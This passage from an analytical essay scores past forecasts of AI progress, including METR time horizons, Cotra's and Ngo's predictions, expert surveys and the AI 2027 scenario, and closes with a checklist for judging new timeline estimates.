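Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. By November the best models had reached about a working week, according to figures Faisal relays, which is at Cotra's 80th percentile. A good forecaster should see results at or above their 80th percentile one time in five, so this miss alone is not evidence of bad calibration.

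The comparison with trend lines is more informative. Cotra later calculated what three trend lines would have predicted for the end of the year, starting from five hours in January. The starting date should have been late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, so the lines reach these values about a month earlier, close to the date of METR's latest results.

| Forecast | Horizon | Error, if the true figure is 40 hours |
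|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2019 to 2025 (doubling every 7 months) | 16 hours | 1.3 doublings too low |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 hours | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Trend since 2024 (doubling every 4 months) | 43 hours | 0.1 doublings too high |
| Trend in 2025 alone (doubling every 3.5 months) | 54 hours | 0.4 doublings too high |
| Cotra's new guess in March | Over 100 hours | At least 1.3 doublings too high |

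Cotra's forecast was more accurate than the long-run trend but less accurate than both recent trends. The long-run trend includes several slower years, and Cotra gave it too much weight by relying on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. The January median was a compromise between that rule and the faster trend. Cotra concluded that using only the previous year would have been better.

The March guess shows the risk of overcorrecting. Cotra raised the estimate more than fourfold after one impressive model, and the new estimate now looks about as wrong as the seven-year trend, in the opposite direction. This comparison is provisional because the guess was for the end of December and for tasks like those in METR's older collection, while the November figure comes from a new collection.

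Others also expected too much from a speed-up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) looks back at arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Progress had sped up, but the doubling time had only fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135. Treating a dramatic further acceleration as the most likely outcome would therefore have been a mistake in both years.

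The resolution rule matters because METR can revise its estimate of a model's horizon even when the model has not changed. It raised Opus 4.5's from 4 hours 48 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes when it enlarged its task collection, and lowered Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours to 12 when it corrected a modelling mistake.

### Ten tasks, scored early

Cotra also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier ones by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for the harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how these forecasts stood in mid-August.

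AI had clearly succeeded at two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI could probably make a simple two-hour visual novel. Nobody had found a convincing four-minute film made from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models that helped with the scoring gave conflicting answers on whether an agent could organize a child's birthday party, and Cotra called that task unclear.

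AI agents had not clearly succeeded at any of the harder tasks. They were still far from planning a wedding for 100 guests. They came closest to writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. Agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and thought the agents had beaten the prediction in spirit.

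If four easier tasks and one harder one succeed by the deadline, the average Brier score will be 0.16, which is better than 0.25. Cotra thinks AI reached these milestones 30–50% faster than expected, but notes that they were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Richard Ngo proposed rating AI by comparing it with human experts who are given a set amount of time for a task. In 2023 he listed ten things he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025, and four at which he expected the best people to still be ahead.

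| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level awareness of their own situation | No verdict | No test or passing score |
| Write better real-world plans than any person | No verdict | Would need a contest across many businesses |
| Do better than most peer reviewers | No verdict | No measure of a good review |
| Design, code and distribute whole apps | Partly right | Agents could write simple apps, but there is less evidence that they distributed them unaided |
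| Beat anyone at any 10-minute office computer task | Wrong | Agents still failed at many simple tasks |
| Write award-winning stories and publishable books | No verdict | Awards vary enormously, and anyone can self-publish |
| Generate coherent five-minute films | Probably wrong | No convincing four-minute example eight months later |
| Pass a 2023 test of self-replication | No verdict | The testers, now METR, moved on to other measures |
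| 5% of American adults report romantic or sexual chats with AI, and 1% a strong attachment | No verdict | No survey named |
| Cooperate without training to do so | No verdict | No standard for a "clear example" |
| People still better at novels | Right | AI's writing was still poor in 2026 |
| People still better at plans lasting several days | Right | The best horizon was about five hours |
| People still better at scientific breakthroughs | Right | The famous AI proofs came in 2026 |
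| People still better at manual work | Right | Agents still hired people for it |

Half of the list can't be scored, even though most of it seemed clear enough in 2023. Of the rest, Ngo's predictions about what AI would not yet do better than people were all correct, but two of the three about what it would do were too optimistic. The prediction about office tasks failed partly because it was so absolute. By the end of 2025 the best agent completed 72.6% of the simple tasks on the computer-use test OSWorld, which is roughly what people managed in the original study but far short of beating every person at every task.

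Ngo allowed for such disputes. Most of the predictions were really for about two years ahead, and Ngo added nine months in case other people applied stricter standards.

### Surveys and tournaments

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers saw an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The estimate hardly changed in six years and then moved 13 years earlier in one, so the researchers had not anticipated the kind of evidence that changed their minds.

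In another round in December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to a similar mistake, having given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

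Professional forecasters did no better on mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, *superforecasters*, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

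The institute's current panel, LEAP, has also been too cautious. According to Todd, most members expected the best 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the total reached $100 billion by July. But the panel was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

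Forecasters who already expected rapid progress predicted 2025 AI progress more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
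| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark errors are in both directions. Public concern about technology was less than a third of the forecast, while revenue was almost twice the forecast. The revenue question used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion, but tripling that would still have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

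People who expected human-level AI before 2030 did no better or worse on the survey than those who expected it later. Forecasting next year's benchmarks well is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade, since two people can agree on every benchmark and still disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* was unusually easy to score because it gave figures for particular months. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, compared its 2025 figures with what had happened and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

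That number depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by topic gives 58–66%, while treating all 15 separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

The individual results are mixed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error. The scenario's accuracy on time horizons therefore depends on which of the two is used for comparison.

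An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, estimated in September 2025 that events were only about a month behind the scenario, largely by checking whether each described development had happened. Qualitative predictions like these are easier to meet than quantitative ones, and the scenario's authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of overall progress to 70–90% of the forecast pace. They marked as a miss the prediction that China would combine its AI companies into one national project. AI's contribution to the speed of research was also well behind the forecast, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

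Less than three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the change may be real, but a swing from badly behind to well ahead in one quarter shows that nobody can measure the contribution well.

*AI 2027*'s forecasts look much less accurate when compared with work inside AI companies. In Naam's comparison, the 80% horizons at OpenAI are 111 times shorter than the scenario implies. The scenario has therefore been roughly right about benchmarks and revenue, but much too optimistic about how reliably AI completes long, ordinary research tasks.

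Another well-known forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates this as well behind schedule, as the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. So some forecasters overestimated revenue, even though most people underestimated it.

### Errors that recur

Forecasters have mostly expected benchmark results to come later than they did, especially in mathematics. Todd attributes this to averaging the faster trend since 2024 with the slower one before it, as Cotra did, and to treating progress at low scores as slow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and two or three more doublings take the score to 16% or 32%. But nearly every benchmark figure in Cotra's forecasts for 2025 was too high.

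Forecasts of effects on real work have more often been too early. Ngo was too early about office tasks, as was the AI Futures Project about long research tasks inside AI companies. Revenue forecasts are the major exception, but customers can spend heavily on agents that still need supervision. Revenue is therefore a poor substitute for a success rate when assessing a goal-to-action mapper, which has to achieve the goal by itself.

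AI company leaders have tended to be too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Over the past 18 months, their forecasts would have been quite accurate if "in six months" were read as "in six to 18 months."

Forecasters also redefine their targets. Cotra originally defined near-full automation of AI research as the point where a company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. By August, Cotra was instead asking whether the company would be better off losing its staff or its AI agents. The AI Futures Project lowered the time horizon it thought necessary for automated coding. Both changes had reasons, since people learn what a target requires as AI approaches it. But the original forecast can only be checked against the original target.

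The wording of a survey question can affect forecasts more than new evidence does. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The first group gave an even chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap is larger than any change between survey rounds, so a single date from such a survey means little without the exact question.

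### Whether there will be a warning sign

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that there will be no agreed sign that AGI is close. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He thought that, without an equivalent for AGI, experts would still be able to call it distant shortly before it arrived.

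Many people changed their AI forecasts in 2026, but for different reasons and at different times. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of Opus 4.6. Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind because of mathematics. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic, and Mowshowitz writes that the report changed many other people's views too. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) found in April and May that both groups expected AI to have more impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

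Cotra's forecast changed for a different reason. In November 2025, when the best horizon was about two hours, a forecaster could extend the trend and argue that AI would not automate its own research soon. By March, Cotra no longer saw any solid trend that ruled this out. Cotra had lost a reason to think automation was distant, though there was still no direct sign that it was close.

The METR report is the best candidate for an alarm, but Anthropic had redacted so much of the evidence that it was a poor one. Naam published the case against the popular charts about two weeks later, and at the end of the month Ege Erdil still gave a median of 2040 for full automation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers seven pieces of evidence, including rapidly growing revenue and agents that still struggle to run a business, then gives four reasons why AGI could still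 be a long way off.

Events so far in 2026 support Yudkowsky's claim that no single sign would produce agreement. They count against a stronger version, in which informed people don't change their minds until it is too late, since many changed their views in the same direction within a few months. Whether they did so in time depends on when AGI arrives. A sign that produces agreement could still appear, and it would be easier to recognize if people said now what they would conclude from, for example, an agent that ran a shop profitably for a year without help.

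### A checklist for a new estimate

- **What would prove it wrong, and by when?** "Powerful AI by early 2027", a prediction by Anthropic, was too vague to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to define it, and then gave it a chance of about 6%.
- **Who decides, and using which version of the test?** The rule should cover what happens if the testers change the tasks or stop using them.
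- **How sure is the forecaster?** Look for a probability or a range. A lone date can't be checked for calibration.
- **What do simple trend lines give?** Work out the answer from the past year or two and from the longer record. If the estimate is far from both, the forecaster should be able to explain why.
- **Is it about test scores or finished work?** If the evidence comes from benchmarks and the conclusion is about jobs, look for an explicit allowance for the difference.
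- **Does the answer survive a change of wording?** Ask about tasks and then occupations, or ask for the chance by 2035 and then for the date at which the chance is 50%.
- **What should happen within a year if the estimate is right?** Redwood Research criticized Anthropic for offering no intermediate predictions. Without them, nobody can tell that a forecast is going wrong until its date arrives.
- **How independent is the support?** Five methods that all use one company's data can all be wrong for the same reason.
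- **What is the forecaster's full record?** Count the misses and the predictions that nobody could score, preferably using someone else's grading.
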